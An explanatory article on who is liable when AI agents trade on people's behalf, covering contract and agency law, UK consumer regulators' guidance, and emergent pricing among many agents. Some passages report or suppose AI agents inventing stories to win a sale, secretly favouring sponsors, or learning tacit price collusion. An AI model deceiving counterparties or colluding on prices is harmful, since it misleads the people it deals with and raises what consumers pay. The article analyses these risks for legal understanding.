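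A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the UN General Assembly has only recommended that countries consider this one. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for international contracts, including deals between machines, so a sale between two neighbours is not its main concern. It is meant to supplement the electronic commerce laws that more than a hundred jurisdictions have based on earlier UNCITRAL texts. It leaves other laws to regulate how companies design automated systems and what they must disclose about them.

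### Why Claude is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, with the consent of both. Estate agents and employees who make purchases for a company are examples. An agent can commit the principal to a contract and in return owes the principal certain duties, above all loyalty. A broker selling someone's house, for instance, can't secretly take money from the buyer.

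The Uniform Act's definition of a person covers individuals, corporations, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity", but not software. The commissioners call an electronic agent a tool and explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

If a human agent exceeds his instructions when buying something, his principal can sometimes refuse the deal, and the seller may then have a claim against the agent. The principal can also sue the agent for disloyalty. Claude cannot be sued and has no money, so the user bears the loss unless she can shift it to the other trader or to the company that supplied the AI agent.

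A US appeals court also looked to the user in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The court overturned a March 2026 order that had temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). It ruled that the person who directs an agent to a password-protected website is responsible for accessing it, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such traffic. The case was about website access, so it doesn't settle who pays for an unwanted purchase.

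### A second snowboard from a stranger

Suppose the man whose agent bought him a duplicate snowboard had got it from a stranger for $80 and wanted to cancel the purchase. Under section 14, the two agents probably made a contract, and his agent's acceptance counts as his own.

The Uniform Act's rule about errors wouldn't help the man, because his own agent made the mistake. The rule covers a person who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100. That person can cancel if the software gave them no chance to correct the slip, provided that they report it promptly, return the goods and haven't benefited from them. The commissioners leave errors by a person's own agent to the ordinary law of mistake.

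Under that law, if only one party was mistaken, that party can usually cancel only if the other had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party didn't bear the risk of it. The seller couldn't have known that the buyer already owned the same snowboard. The buyer had also chosen to let an agent buy things without asking him, so a court could well decide that the risk was his. He would probably have to pay the $80 and try to resell the board.

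The Model Law has an optional article on unexpected actions that leads to the same result. It stops the seller from relying on what the agent did if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that the buyer didn't expect it. A buyer who asks for snowboarding gear can expect a snowboard, and the seller doesn't know whether he already owns one.

The article would be more useful if the agent had offered $800 for the $80 board, because a human seller should suspect an error. But if the seller also used an agent, no human would have seen the offer, and a court would have to decide what the seller should have known about a conversation between two programs.

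The man would be better off in Britain if the seller were a shop. Consumers there generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase from a business for any reason, but this right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer protection law, advises businesses to make sure that their agents respect cancellation rights.

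He might also ask his bank for the money back. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where panelists discussed how to verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what its owner authorised. In Project Deal, the system prompt would have been good evidence of that authorisation, so users who expect disputes have a reason to keep a copy of their instructions.

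### A sale won by an invented story

In Project Deal, an agent arranging something free blamed a house move for its slow reply. Suppose instead that a stranger's agent invents a story to sell a folding bike for $65, and the buyer finds out. The agents have still made a contract, and whether the buyer can cancel it depends on what the story was.

The buyer has a good case if the seller's agent falsely claimed that a mechanic had just replaced the tyres. In general US contract law, an important false statement that persuades someone to agree can be grounds for cancelling, even if the seller believed it. The seller can't easily blame her software, because its messages count as hers. The Model Law also states that using an automated system doesn't in itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a rule.

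If the agent said only that its owner was moving house on Saturday, the buyer would have to show that this affected his decision. It might have if, for example, he raised his offer to get the bike before she left.

Damages for fraud would be harder to win. Fraud normally requires someone to know that a statement is false, or not to care whether it is true, and the seller never saw the message. Her position would be weaker if she had kept using her agent after it had invented things.

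According to the CMA, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. But these duties apply to businesses, so they wouldn't protect a buyer who doesn't know that Meta's Muse is answering for a private seller.

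### What the supplier owes the user

The company that supplies a personal agent is a business, and the person using it is a consumer, even when the agent trades with another private person. On 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) explained what this means for suppliers. They have to tell people about an agent's risks and limitations when they sign up and while they use it. Users need an easy way to control how much the agent can do alone, and the terms shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA.

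The CMA works on this with Britain's regulators for finance, data protection and communications, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces a joint statement on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. In November the four regulators sent ministers a letter, published by the DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect of companies that launch such agents. The regulators' view that existing law already applies is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's position.

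*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA's research paper, is less confident. It calls current law a strong foundation but acknowledges new questions about whether existing protections are fit for purpose. It also raises the concern that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". The paper describes an imagined service that shops and switches suppliers for a customer, and its list of safeguards includes clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. This recommendation suggests that the law does not already make clear who would be liable.

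A user who complains about the quality of her agent would probably get little help from the law. British law requires a business to perform a paid service with reasonable care and skill. An agent that ignored its user's price limit might well fall short of that standard, but one that sold a bike for $38 when a better agent would have got $65 probably wouldn't. People who hire mediocre human negotiators can't usually claim the difference between their result and the best one available.

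The rules on disclosure are stronger, but they don't clearly require a company to name the model. The CMA expects a service that finds deals to reveal how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. In Runs B and C, Anthropic secretly gave half the participants a weaker model for research. A company that did the same to its customers after advertising its best model would be misleading them under existing rules. If it had promised only "an AI agent", a customer would have to argue that the choice of model was key information or an important limitation, and could cite Project Deal's price gap in support.

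Consumer law also offers some protection against disloyalty. According to *Agentic AI and consumers*, an agent that steers or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. That could cover an agent that is free to use but secretly favours a sponsor's products. A human broker's duty is stricter, because a secret payment from the other side breaches it even if the client loses nothing. The CMA expects suppliers to put their customers' interests at the heart of an agent's design, but that expectation is not a duty of loyalty that a user can enforce in court.

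Anthropic's statement was therefore wrong about contracts when it appeared in April 2026. It was also too broad about consumer protection, because the CMA had published its guidance more than six weeks earlier. The statement is more accurate if Anthropic meant rules written specifically for AI models that trade on people's behalf. A person who has a weak agent, or who doesn't know which model is trading for her, still has no obvious claim against anyone.

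### Harm from many agents at once

Some harms may come from many deals together rather than from any one. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that people are bound by what others agree to with their authority. On this view, each deal an agent makes has a person who authorised it. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they may settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, and everyone's agent has to bargain within them.

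For example, suppose most agents come to split the difference between opening offers, as Rowan's and Celine's did over the folding bike. If the buyer opens at $40, a seller who honestly opens at $60 gets $50, while one who opens at $80 gets $60. Honest sellers get less under this custom, but no agent has lied or broken its instructions, and no contract is invalid.

Baronchelli's evidence comes mostly from simulations. He cites Calvano and colleagues, who found that simple pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who found the same with language models. In his own team's study, language models earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no model showed it alone, so testing each agent separately would have missed it. But no model loses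 anything by agreeing on a name, whereas a buyer who dislikes the going price has a reason to look elsewhere.

High prices are therefore a greater danger where a few companies dominate than in a second-hand market with thousands of sellers. The CMA also warns of this risk in concentrated markets, and in *Agentic AI and consumers* it holds businesses responsible for pricing decisions that their AI systems shape. But competition law mainly targets agreements between companies, and an agreement is hard to prove when each company's software has merely learned to respond to the others'.

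Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide those powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put the harm right. The seller who opened at an honest $60 has nobody to complain about, while the man with two snowboards can at least complain to his seller, the supplier or a regulator.
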